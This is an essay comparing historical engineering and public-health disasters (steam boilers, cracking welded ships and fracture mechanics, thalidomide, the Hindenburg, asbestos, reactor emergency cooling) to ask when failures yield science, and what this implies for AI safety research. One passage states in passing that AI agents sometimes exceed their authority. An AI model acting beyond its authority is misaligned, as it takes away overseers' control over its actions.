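A worse disaster, the 1830 explosion of the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis, did lead to research. It killed about 60 people, and the House instructed the Treasury Secretary to investigate. The Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran careful experiments and blew up boilers in a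 quarry.

The historian John G. Burke described the results in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), which Langlois and colleagues quote. Bache's team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to the common belief that it did and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team also found that the more water they injected into a boiler full of very hot steam, the further the pressure fell. This contradicted another popular theory, that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. Finally, the team showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, as the stress calculation predicts for weakened metal.

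Highly visible explosions had led to new understanding, but not to thermodynamics. Bache's team tested the suspected causes one at a time, which didn't require a general theory of heat.

The nearest thing to a link between the two sciences comes from France. In the 1820s the French government was preparing safety rules for boilers and asked the Academy of Sciences to measure how the pressure of steam rises with its temperature. Pierre Dulong and François Arago extended the measurements to 24 atmospheres and published them around 1830. Such data were useful to physicists working on heat, so concern about safety contributed something to thermodynamics. But the results appeared several years after Carnot's book, and his argument did not depend on them.

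Even in America, the experiments' findings were slow to reach the people who ran boilers. The Institute published them in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a new report, with a printing of 10,000. Yet the archive *Boiler Explosions* includes a magazine article from 1872 that was still refuting the idea that electricity made boilers explode.

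### Two steamboat laws

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections every six months but set no criteria for them. Inspectors' only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued.

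The 1852 law was much stronger. It created a federal inspection service, required engineers and pilots to be licensed, and required boilers to have good iron, an adequate supply of water and a safety valve in a locked case. Each year inspectors had to fill every boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. A boiler that worked at 110 psi was tested at 165 psi, which raised the stress in its walls from 9,240 psi to 13,860 psi. Because stress rises in proportion to pressure, a boiler that holds at 165 psi should hold at any lower pressure until rust or overheating weakens it.

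The Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard, which *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

Burke saw the laws as the response to a failing system. By one estimate, steamboat explosions killed 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848. Langlois and colleagues, however, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled, and found that the rate had fallen. Their yearly figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, but only about 8 in 1848–52, before the stronger law could have had any effect. Traffic had grown so much that disasters kept happening even as each journey became safer.

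In their paper's statistical models, the 1838 law has no detectable effect, but the 1852 law has a clear one. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged about 63% below what the earlier trend predicted. Other changes may have caused some of that drop. In the years just before 1852, boat owners had widely adopted "doctor pumps", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped, and glass gauges that showed the water level more clearly had become practical. With only 36 years of data, it is hard to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the law.

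Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. They did not test this in their models, and the evidence for it is thin. They found no significant break in the trend from 1850, just after the large reprint of the Institute's findings.

### Insurance and the boiler code

Britain had thermodynamics by the middle of the nineteenth century, but its boilers kept exploding. Bartrip gives official figures of 13 explosions and 28 deaths in the 1820s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. The early records are incomplete and the number of boilers grew enormously, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

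Parliament declined to make inspection compulsory for boilers on land, and private bodies inspected them instead. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose members paid for regular inspections. One of its aims was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Of the 635 steam users invited, 271 had joined by the time it opened. Some stayed away because the association offered no insurance, and it lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up. The Steam Boiler Assurance Company, founded in 1859, sold inspection and insurance together, and by 1864 competition had forced the association to offer a financial guarantee as well.

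Insurers had a reason to prevent explosions, but only in proportion to what they stood to lose. Many owners insured for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection. With so little money at risk, the insurer sometimes didn't bother to inspect. Whether insurers would make AI safer may likewise depend on how large their losses would be.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the same business to the United States in 1866. It still recorded 365 boiler explosions in the country in 1897. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted uniform rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a model code for the whole country, whose first edition is dated 1914. The code set standards for materials, joints and wall thickness, with a safety factor of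 five.

Engineers had known the stress formula and the main causes of explosions for decades by then. Brockton helped turn that knowledge into enforceable rules but added little to the understanding of why boilers fail. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) reports that pressure-vessel safety advanced largely empirically for many decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents, and that catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare.

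### How far the precedent applies to AI

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are right that engineers needed more knowledge as they raised the pressure, but they name the wrong science. The price of coal led to a general theory of how much work heat can do, which physicists completed around 1850. Boiler explosions led to experiments on particular causes in the 1830s, but engineers did not build the results into a national code until 1914. Research tends to answer the questions its funders want answered. AI developers pay heavily for computing, so they have a reason to fund theory that makes training cheaper, but that theory could do about as little for safety as Carnot's did for the strength of boilers.

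Boilers were also easier to learn from than AI models are. They exploded hundreds of times, usually with few deaths, and engineers could examine the broken plates. More pressure always meant more stress, which gave engineers the scale of severity that AI testers lack.

AI may have an advantage over steam. The efficiency of a steam engine and the strength of its boiler are separate physical problems, but a neural network's abilities and its tendency to break rules come from the same training. Developers who wanted a theory of training to save money might therefore learn something about safety from it too. The theory of scaling laws doesn't yet help in this way, because it predicts only average error.

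## When did disasters produce new science, and when only rules?

Engineers learned about particular causes from boiler explosions, but did not gain a general theory. The welded merchant ships of the Second World War are a better example of failure leading to science. Hundreds of hulls cracked, and a few split in two. Research on the broken steel contributed to fracture mechanics, the theory engineers now use to calculate how large a crack an aircraft or a reactor vessel can safely have.

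The number of deaths doesn't decide whether a disaster produces science. The broken ships killed 26 people. The fire on the airship *Hindenburg*, the sedative thalidomide and the mineral asbestos each killed more, and asbestos killed thousands of times more. Yet thalidomide led to a drug law almost fifty years before anyone found the protein it acts on. Passenger airships disappeared after the *Hindenburg*, and asbestos led to bans only after a century of warnings.

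### Welded ships in cold weather

In the 1930s naval treaties made saving weight important, and shipbuilders increasingly replaced riveting, with which they had long experience, with welding, which joins steel plates by melting their edges together. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding Versus Riveting New Construction* (1937) pointed out that engineers could calculate how a riveted joint would perform, whereas welded joints "have no background of long usage". Welding was also fast, so American yards used it to build thousands of cargo ships and tankers during the Second World War.

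At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* was lying in still water at its builder's dock in Portland, Oregon, in air of about −3°C. Its deck and sides cracked through with a bang heard a mile away, and the ship folded on its bottom plate. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from a British welding research organisation, gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 megapascals (MPa). Steel of that kind usually withstands about 400 MPa in an ordinary tensile test, so the deck had a safety factor of nearly six, more than the five required by the American boiler code.

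A sister ship broke in two outside New York harbour that March, and in April the government set up a board of investigation. By the time of its final report in 1946, the board had records of 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970 had fractures. Most of the damage was minor. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016), which defends the *Schenectady*'s builder, quotes the board's finding that only 25 ships had cracked completely across the deck or bottom, and that eight of those sank.

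People disagreed about the cause of the fractures. *Weak Seams* (Tassava, 2003) reports that engineers blamed poor workmanship by the welders and argued that engineers should have more authority over the shipyards. Scientific American's *Ship Welding Wins* (October 1945) blamed stresses that welding locks into the metal, but the board found that these stresses made no material difference. According to UNC Charlotte's summary, the board attributed 25% of 2,504 fractures to faulty workmanship alone and 55% to designs so poor that perfect workmanship would hardly have helped. It attributed the rest to workmanship and design together.

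The cracks started at bad welds and sharp corners, but the board concluded that they could spread because the steel was sensitive to notches at the temperatures in which the ships sailed. At Cambridge, the metallurgist Constance Tipper showed that above a critical temperature this kind of steel stretches before it breaks, and below that temperature it snaps. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper* credits her with demonstrating that the steel was at fault, and not welding as such. The same steel had served well enough in riveted ships, where a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate. Welding turns the plates into one continuous piece of metal, so a crack can keep going.

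The ships became safer before anyone had a theory of why they broke. By 1946 the board could report that changes to existing hulls, better designs and better yard practice had curbed the "serious epidemic" of fractures. The Cambridge University Engineering Department notes that the full implications of Tipper's work became clear only in the 1950s.

Engineers also needed a way to choose better steel. In the Charpy test, a pendulum breaks a small notched bar, and the energy the pendulum loses shows how tough the bar was. Researchers tested plates from broken ships and found that the results matched where cracks had started, spread and stopped. By the early 1950s they treated the temperature at which a bar absorbed 15 foot-pounds (20 joules) as a warning threshold. This law was empirical, and like such laws often do, it failed when the materials changed. TWI reports that after steelmakers changed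 the alloys, grain size or heat treatment, steel could be dangerous even at higher absorbed energies, so a single fixed limit no longer worked.

### How a neglected paper became fracture mechanics

The British engineer A. A. Griffith had published the basis of a better method in 1921, which was to track the energy involved in cracking. A stretched plate stores energy like a spring. As a crack grows, the plate releases some of that energy, but creating the crack's new surfaces uses energy.

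Take a crack of length 2a in a wide plate under stress σ. For each unit of thickness, the energy released is πσ²a²/E, where E measures the stiffness of the material. The energy used is 4γa, where γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of surface. If the crack doubles in length, the plate releases four times as much energy but the surfaces use only twice as much. Beyond a certain length, any further growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs on by itself. That point comes when

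σ√(πa) = √(2γE)

The left side describes the load and the crack, and the right side describes the material. Griffith confirmed the relation by bursting cracked glass tubes and bulbs.

Erdogan (2000), in *Fracture mechanics*, a history of the field, says engineers largely ignored Griffith's work until the early 1950s. They had reason to, because metal flows around the tip of a crack before it breaks, and this takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as making the new surface. Applied literally to steel, Griffith's formula would have predicted failure from cracks a thousand times shorter than those a plate can withstand.

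In the late 1940s George Irwin, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the scientist Egon Orowan separately proposed adding the energy of this flow to Griffith's equation. Irwin then found that the stresses close to the tip of any crack follow the same few patterns, whatever the shape of the structure. For a crack that the load pulls straight open, a single number gives their size. Irwin called it the stress intensity factor, K, and set out the general theory in 1957. For the crack described above,

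K = σ√(πa)

The plate breaks when K reaches the material's toughness, which a laboratory can measure. Suppose the stress is 150 MPa and the steel has a toughness of 150 MPa√m in warm weather. The plate can then tolerate a crack with a half-length of about 32 cm. If cold reduces the toughness to 50 MPa√m, the tolerable half-length is only 3.5 cm, so a threefold drop in toughness shortens the tolerable crack ninefold. An inspector would probably not overlook a crack 64 cm in full length, but could easily miss one of 7 cm.

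The average stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck was lower than in this example, but the break started at a bad weld where the design concentrated the stress. If the local stress was three times the average, steel with a toughness of 50 MPa√m could tolerate a crack with a half-length of only about 2 cm there. A safety factor of six on strength gave no protection, because strength doesn't measure how well steel resists the spread of a crack.

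K also lets engineers apply a result from one size to another. A test plate with a 1 cm half-crack under 450 MPa has the same K as a hull plate with a 9 cm half-crack under 150 MPa. If the first holds, the second should too, provided the steel and temperature are the same and the zone of flowing metal is small compared with the crack. Engineers could not scale Charpy test results this way. Dally (2002), in *George R. Irwin*, recalls that Irwin became interested in fracture after seeing thick armour plates crack in firing trials, although small bars of the same steel had seemed ductile.

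That story complicates the claim that the ships gave rise to the theory. Irwin started from armour, and Grainger College of Engineering's *George Rankin Irwin* says the Navy's investigation of brittle fracture had been running for about five years when he took it over in July 1946, so it must have started before the *Schenectady* broke. But the ship failures made fracture an urgent problem and kept the research funded. Erdogan gives them much of the credit for the research that followed, along with the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner.

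The Comet also shows the danger of making repairs without knowing the cause of a failure. One broke up over the Mediterranean on 10 January 1954. The operators withdrew their Comets, modified them and resumed flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a Comet under water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin had been through 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones when it split from the corner of a window. Repeated loading had caused fatigue, which is gradual cracking under stresses the metal could easily bear once.

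By then aircraft makers had their own reasons to want a theory. Erdogan attributes the rapid growth of fracture mechanics to support from the aerospace industry, led by Boeing, federal funding, and researchers' enthusiasm. In the 1970s the field changed how engineers design critical structures. They now assume that cracks are always present, use K to predict how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to catch them in time. The theory came too late to help the wartime ships, but it also applied to structures built after they broke.

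### A drug law without a mechanism

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Because mice and rats tolerated very high doses, the company declared it completely safe, even for pregnant women with morning sickness, according to *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018). Grünenthal withdrew the drug in 1961. By then it may have caused birth defects in nearly 10,000 children, about half of whom died in childhood. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) reports that a single 50 mg tablet in early pregnancy was enough to cause such defects.

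Most American families escaped the harm thalidomide caused because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judged the safety evidence inadequate and refused to approve the drug. The manufacturer had already sent it to 1,200 doctors for trials. About 20,000 Americans took it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and the FDA linked it to 17 children born with deformities.

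President Kennedy signed a new drug law on 10 October 1962, less than a year after the German withdrawal. It passed quickly partly because much of the work was already done. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertisements. After thalidomide, Kefauver added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously. Under the old law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. The new law required FDA approval before sale, controlled trials to show that a drug works, and reports of serious side effects afterwards.

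The law could work without an explanation of how thalidomide caused harm, partly because a drug stays the same after approval. The harm also appeared within nine months, in a form so unusual that doctors could trace it to the drug. A regulator that can see the damage, identify the product and keep it off the market doesn't need to understand the biochemistry.

Choosing a test animal is harder when no one knows how a drug causes harm. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* gives the harmful dose in humans as 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, while mice given 4,000 mg per kilogram, 8,000 times as much, did not develop the typical defects. Rabbits and monkeys do develop them, but researchers could learn this only by testing one species after another.

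*Identification of a primary target of thalidomide teratogenicity* (Ito, Ando and colleagues, 2010) gave the first good explanation of how thalidomide causes deformities. The researchers fixed thalidomide to tiny beads, collected the proteins that bound to it, and found one called cereblon. They then gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide cannot bind, and this reversed the deformities. Cereblon is part of the machinery that marks proteins for destruction. When thalidomide attaches to it, cells destroy proteins they would normally keep.

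In 2018 Katherine Donovan and colleagues identified one of these as SALL4, a protein that drives limb growth. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have deformities so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken them for victims of the drug. Rodents have slightly different versions of both proteins, which helps to explain why the early tests did not reveal the danger. The explanation is incomplete, because mice with a partly human form of cereblon do not develop limb defects either.

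Thalidomide's medical uses seem to have contributed as much to this research as the disaster did. In 1965 doctors found that it relieved a complication of leprosy, and in 1999 they found that it worked against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Companies developed stronger relatives of the drug and had a reason to learn how they all worked. Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues, who include two of cereblon's discoverers, write that after 2010 researchers concentrated on the drug's benefits rather than the birth defects.

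### The end of the passenger airship

On 6 May 1937 the German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and 36 people died. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire, and few accidents have been so visible. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has used the disaster as a warning about what could happen to AI.

The *Hindenburg* fire taught engineers little. They already knew that hydrogen burns, and the airship's designers had wanted to use helium, which doesn't. But the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and restricted exports. American and German investigators both thought an electrical discharge had probably lit leaking hydrogen. They could not establish why the hydrogen was leaking, and engineers still argue about it.

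Nobody needed to know what caused the Hindenburg fire badly enough to pay for a long research programme. Helium would have prevented the fire whatever had caused the leak, but in 1938 the US government refused to sell it to Nazi Germany. The Hindenburg's sister ship flew for a while but never carried paying passengers. In 1939 Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in aeroplanes, which were much faster than airships.

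Aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships even without the Hindenburg fire, and Britain had already given up on airships after the R101 crashed in 1930. Because customers had an alternative by the time of the fire, the industry could disappear without anyone finding out exactly what had gone wrong. Shipbuilders in 1943 could not give up ships, and going back to rivets would have slowed wartime production.

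### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos harmed people slowly, not in a single disaster. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. The UK government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century later. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to control, cites both dates.

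*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the same collection, traces what happened in between. In 1899 a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked his account. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study in 1930 examined 363 workers and found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job, but in none of those with less than four.

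Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules a year later. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out riskier work such as fitting insulation. From 1931 to 1968, the authorities brought just two prosecutions.

Meanwhile, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported in 1955 that workers with at least 20 years of exposure to asbestos had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Five years later, doctors in South Africa published a study of 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two had been near asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

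Researchers linked asbestos to disease by counting cases, and that evidence was enough to justify a ban. A Dutch estimate suggests that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims. Biologists were still unsure in 2001 how the fibres cause disease, but this was not why governments delayed bans.

The delay was due partly to profits and jobs and partly to the diseases themselves, which appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Factories gradually became less dusty, so whenever researchers showed that old conditions had been deadly, the industry could reply that conditions had improved. Finding out whether the newer conditions were also deadly would take another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

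In 1982 Yorkshire TV broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life*, about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. The film contained no new science, but it made a well-documented harm hard for politicians to ignore. In response, the government lowered the exposure limits and carried out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier.

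A collection of ignored warnings that proved correct could make all warnings seem reliable. To address this objection, the agency examined 88 supposed false alarms in its second volume, in 2013, and judged that only four were actually false. This is only partly reassuring, because the list is unlikely to include warnings that everyone forgot when nothing happened.

### When organisations already know the risk

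Asbestos supports the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) that people usually knew about the dangers behind famous disasters but failed to act, so a lack of science is often not the problem. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for the accuracy of AI classifiers.

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned that launching in cold weather was dangerous. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank. The risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

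Kroll and colleagues see similar habits in AI companies. Staff treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, reward fast releases, and run safety reviews that cannot stop a launch. These examples don't show how common the habits are. The suggested remedies are mostly organisational: protecting people who raise concerns, keeping records that investigators can trace, and agreeing in advance which findings will halt a project.

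Site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, already works partly this way. Managers set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept, and can delay new features when a service exceeds it. Kroll and colleagues concede that this depends on managers wanting a reputation for reliability. They think the pressure has to come from outside the company when safety conflicts with its interests.

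Their account fits asbestos very well and the *Hindenburg* fairly well. It fits thalidomide less well. Grünenthal could have admitted that it had no evidence the drug was safe in human pregnancy, but nobody in 1957 could have deduced the danger from the drug's chemistry. The ships are a mixed case, because engineers had known since 1885 that notches can make steel brittle, but nobody in 1942 could have predicted which plates would snap at −3°C.

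AI has both problems. Developers already know that agents sometimes exceed their authority, so they can strengthen oversight now without waiting for a theory. But they can't use better management to predict which untested conditions will trigger the behaviour. Kroll and colleagues also reject discussion of risks from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from real systems, but brittle welded hulls were a hypothetical danger too until shipyards had built many of them.

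### What set the ships apart

| | Known beforehand | What the failure revealed | Rules and safety practice | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welded ships, from 1943 | Notches can make steel brittle; Griffith had a theory for glass | Ordinary ship steel could snap in the cold | Better hulls by 1946; a test for steel by the early 1950s | Fracture mechanics by 1957 |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | Rodents tolerated it; little evidence on pregnancy | One tablet could cause severe birth defects | US law in 1962 | Target protein in 2010; likely link to limbs in 2018 |
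| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | Hydrogen burns | Little that was new | Passenger airships ended | Source of the leak still in dispute |
| Asbestos, from 1898 | The dust injures lungs | Cancers, decades after exposure | UK dust rules in 1931; bans from the 1990s | Cause settled by 1964; mechanism still unclear in 2001 |

By the 1940s, engineers had seen brittle fractures for more than a century without developing a theory that could predict them. A main chain of the Montrose suspension bridge in Scotland snapped in 1830, a molasses tank in Boston burst in 1919 and killed at least 12 people, and a bridge at Hasselt in Belgium failed in 1938. Erdogan says that engineers before the 1940s routinely blamed such failures on defects in the material.

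Researchers had records of hundreds of failures in ships of a few similar designs, as well as records of the ships that survived. Other structures had no such record, and nobody had compared their failures in the same way, so *A Critical Survey of Brittle Fracture in Carbon Plate Steel Structures* later gathered 64 failures of bridges, tanks and other structures.

Investigators could also examine the damaged ships, because most stayed afloat. The National Bureau of Standards tested steel cut from them, as a Ship Structure Committee report describes. Argentina later let American investigators study its fractured tanker *Capitan*. The results, reported in Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the Tanker Capitan*, supported the board's 1946 conclusions.

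Researchers could also reproduce the failure in a laboratory and vary the temperature, the notch and the load one at a time. In *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958) started brittle fractures at less than half the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently. Irwin could build on Griffith's neglected paper and on the theory of elasticity, which had described since the nineteenth century how solids deform.

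Funding for fracture research also continued long after the public had forgotten the *Schenectady*. In July 1946, the Treasury Secretary appointed the Ship Structure Committee, on the board's recommendation, to finance and coordinate research. Its members included the Coast Guard, the Navy and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ships. The committee paid for the 1958 experiments at Brown University, and its *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) describes fracture as a subject of the committee's fundamental research since 1946.

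Finally, everyone still needed welded steel. Thalidomide's later history suggests how much such a need matters, because companies looked hard for the drug's mechanism once they had patients to treat with it. The ships met all of these conditions, and each of the other cases lacked at least one when the harm came to light, but four cases are too few to prove that every condition is necessary.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

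Continued need is the easiest condition for AI to meet. Companies and governments have invested too much in AI to give it up the way airlines gave up airships, although one company's model could disappear after a bad failure while its rivals carry on. But strong demand doesn't guarantee research, since it can also produce quick repairs, as it did in the shipyards.

An AI failure may leave better evidence than broken steel does. A developer that saves a model's weights and the logs of what it did can rerun the failed system, change one part and see whether the failure goes away, whereas a metallurgist can't reassemble a ship's plate and break it again. But the developer owns the evidence and has a large say in who sees it. The ship investigators had plates from many yards, and they could not have compared steels if each yard had studied only its own.

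Developers can repeat a test on a model thousands of times, but they don't know how far the result carries over to real use. Irwin faced a similar problem with armour plate, because small bars bent where thick plates cracked. He solved it with the stress intensity factor, K, which engineers could apply to both the small test and the large structure. AI testers still lack a common measure that connects their tests to real use.

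The most serious shortage is probably of a theory to extend. Learning mechanics, the mathematical account of training that Simon and colleagues hope for, would serve as elasticity did, but it is still unfinished. Someone would then have to find AI's equivalent of K. The right starting point may already be in print, since engineers thought for thirty years that Griffith's paper was useful only for glass and similar materials. Nobody can identify such a paper in advance, so there is a case for funding several approaches.

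AI companies pay for interpretability research, but the Ship Structure Committee had a lasting budget for studying one kind of failure, and its members all wanted to understand that failure and were not competing to sell ships. Researchers who depend on a single company could lose their funding when its priorities change.

Time may be the hardest thing to supply. Fourteen years passed between the *Schenectady*'s failure and Irwin's 1957 paper, but steel changed slowly enough that the results were still useful. AI developers replace their models within months. By the time researchers explain why a model failed, its developers can say the new one is different, much as asbestos firms said their factories had become cleaner. To answer them, an explanation must also apply to the new model.

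## When has ordinary pressure produced understanding before a disaster?

Fracture mechanics came fourteen years after the *Schenectady* broke, but ordinary institutional pressure has sometimes led people to learn how a technology can fail before it does great harm. The price of coal led to thermodynamics without a disaster, though thermodynamics didn't stop boilers from bursting. Three other cases bear more directly on safety. US regulators demanded research on the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors, chip makers adopted mathematical proof after customers rejected a faulty processor, and university chemists discovered a threat to the ozone layer. All three efforts produced knowledge, but mainly about failures people had already imagined.

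### Regulators and the cooling of reactors

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive atoms in the fuel continue to decay. This decay heat starts at 6% or 7% of full power and falls to about 1% within a few hours. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts.

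In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. It regarded the containment building around each reactor as the last defence if the fuel melted. As reactors grew larger, its advisers began to doubt that the building would hold. *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, reports that a task force confirmed this doubt in October 1967. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

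Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to get such evidence from an experimental reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test. According to *Proving the Principle*, the Idaho National Laboratory's own history, the plan changed to studying emergency cooling systems, because these were supposed to be so foolproof that fuel would never have a chance to melt. But the AEC diverted money from LOFT to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder, and LOFT's completion date slipped from 1971 to 1972, then to 1973 and beyond.

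A much smaller experiment made it necessary to address the issue. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran tests on a rig called Semiscale, which had an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break.

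Semiscale differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But the engineers' calculation methods had not predicted the result, and they had used the same methods to judge that real plants were safe. According to INL, they had to reduce the safety margins they had assumed for commercial cooling systems.

For the first time, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked the White House budget office for more money for research on the safety of ordinary reactors. The AEC also tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists in the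 AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts.

The AEC hoped that public hearings would settle the matter. The hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The NRC history describes the testimony as acrimonious and says the hearings exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation, but they also put those disagreements on the record, and the agency had to answer them.

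### A rule that made ignorance expensive

The final rule took effect in 1974. It required each plant's owner to calculate what would happen if any cooling pipe broke, including the largest, and to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Above that temperature the metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle.

Because engineers were unsure about many steps in the calculation, the rule required pessimistic assumptions. They had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, that decay heat was 20% above the standard estimate, and that the most damaging single failure had disabled part of the emergency equipment. For certain breaks, they also had to treat the emergency water injected early as lost, much as it had been in the Semiscale tests.

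These assumptions let the AEC license reactors before anyone fully understood how they would behave, and gave the industry a financial reason to seek that understanding. If decay heat were the only limit on a plant's power, assuming 20% too much of it would hold the plant to 1/1.2, or 83%, of the power it could safely produce. Other limits apply in practice, so the loss was usually smaller, but an owner who wanted to run a plant at higher power needed evidence that the true margin was larger than assumed.

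Much of that evidence came from computer programs, which engineers call codes, that simulate a reactor losing its water. A code divides the pipes and the reactor vessel into small cells and calculates how much water, steam and heat each cell gains or loses in each fraction of a second. Most of the equations come from the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy, but some, such as the one for how fast hot metal gives up heat to a mixture of steam and water, come from experiments.

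According to INL, the Semiscale tests helped researchers develop these codes. The researchers predicted the result of an experiment, ran it, and used any disagreement to improve the code. This is the kind of understanding that matters for AI, because the aim was to predict what would happen in conditions nobody had tested.

LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. Time magazine reported critics' complaints that nobody had run a real test of a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power. The hottest fuel tubes reached only about 520°C, far below the limit. LOFT was much smaller than a commercial reactor, so engineers needed the codes to apply the result to a full-sized plant. In 1988, after more than a decade of such research, the NRC amended the rule to let owners use realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty.

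The government's ownership of LOFT also mattered. *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018) reports that in the late 1960s the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test the emergency cooling of reactors they had designed. Leyse is a critic of the industry, but the conflict of interest is plain. AI developers have a similar conflict when they evaluate their own models.

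### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it, but much more slowly than it would from a large broken pipe. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank whose level the operators were watching, so the system appeared to have too much water. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle. By the time experts realised what had happened, about half of the core had melted and the reactor was beyond repair.

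Engineers had concentrated on the largest pipe break because it seemed to be the worst case. They assumed that a cooling system that could handle a huge leak could also handle a small one. That was roughly true of the pumps, but a small leak can last for hours, which gives operators time to misread their instruments and intervene. Reactor engineers could rank accidents by the size of the break, a measure of severity that AI testers lack, but this ranking didn't account for what operators might do.

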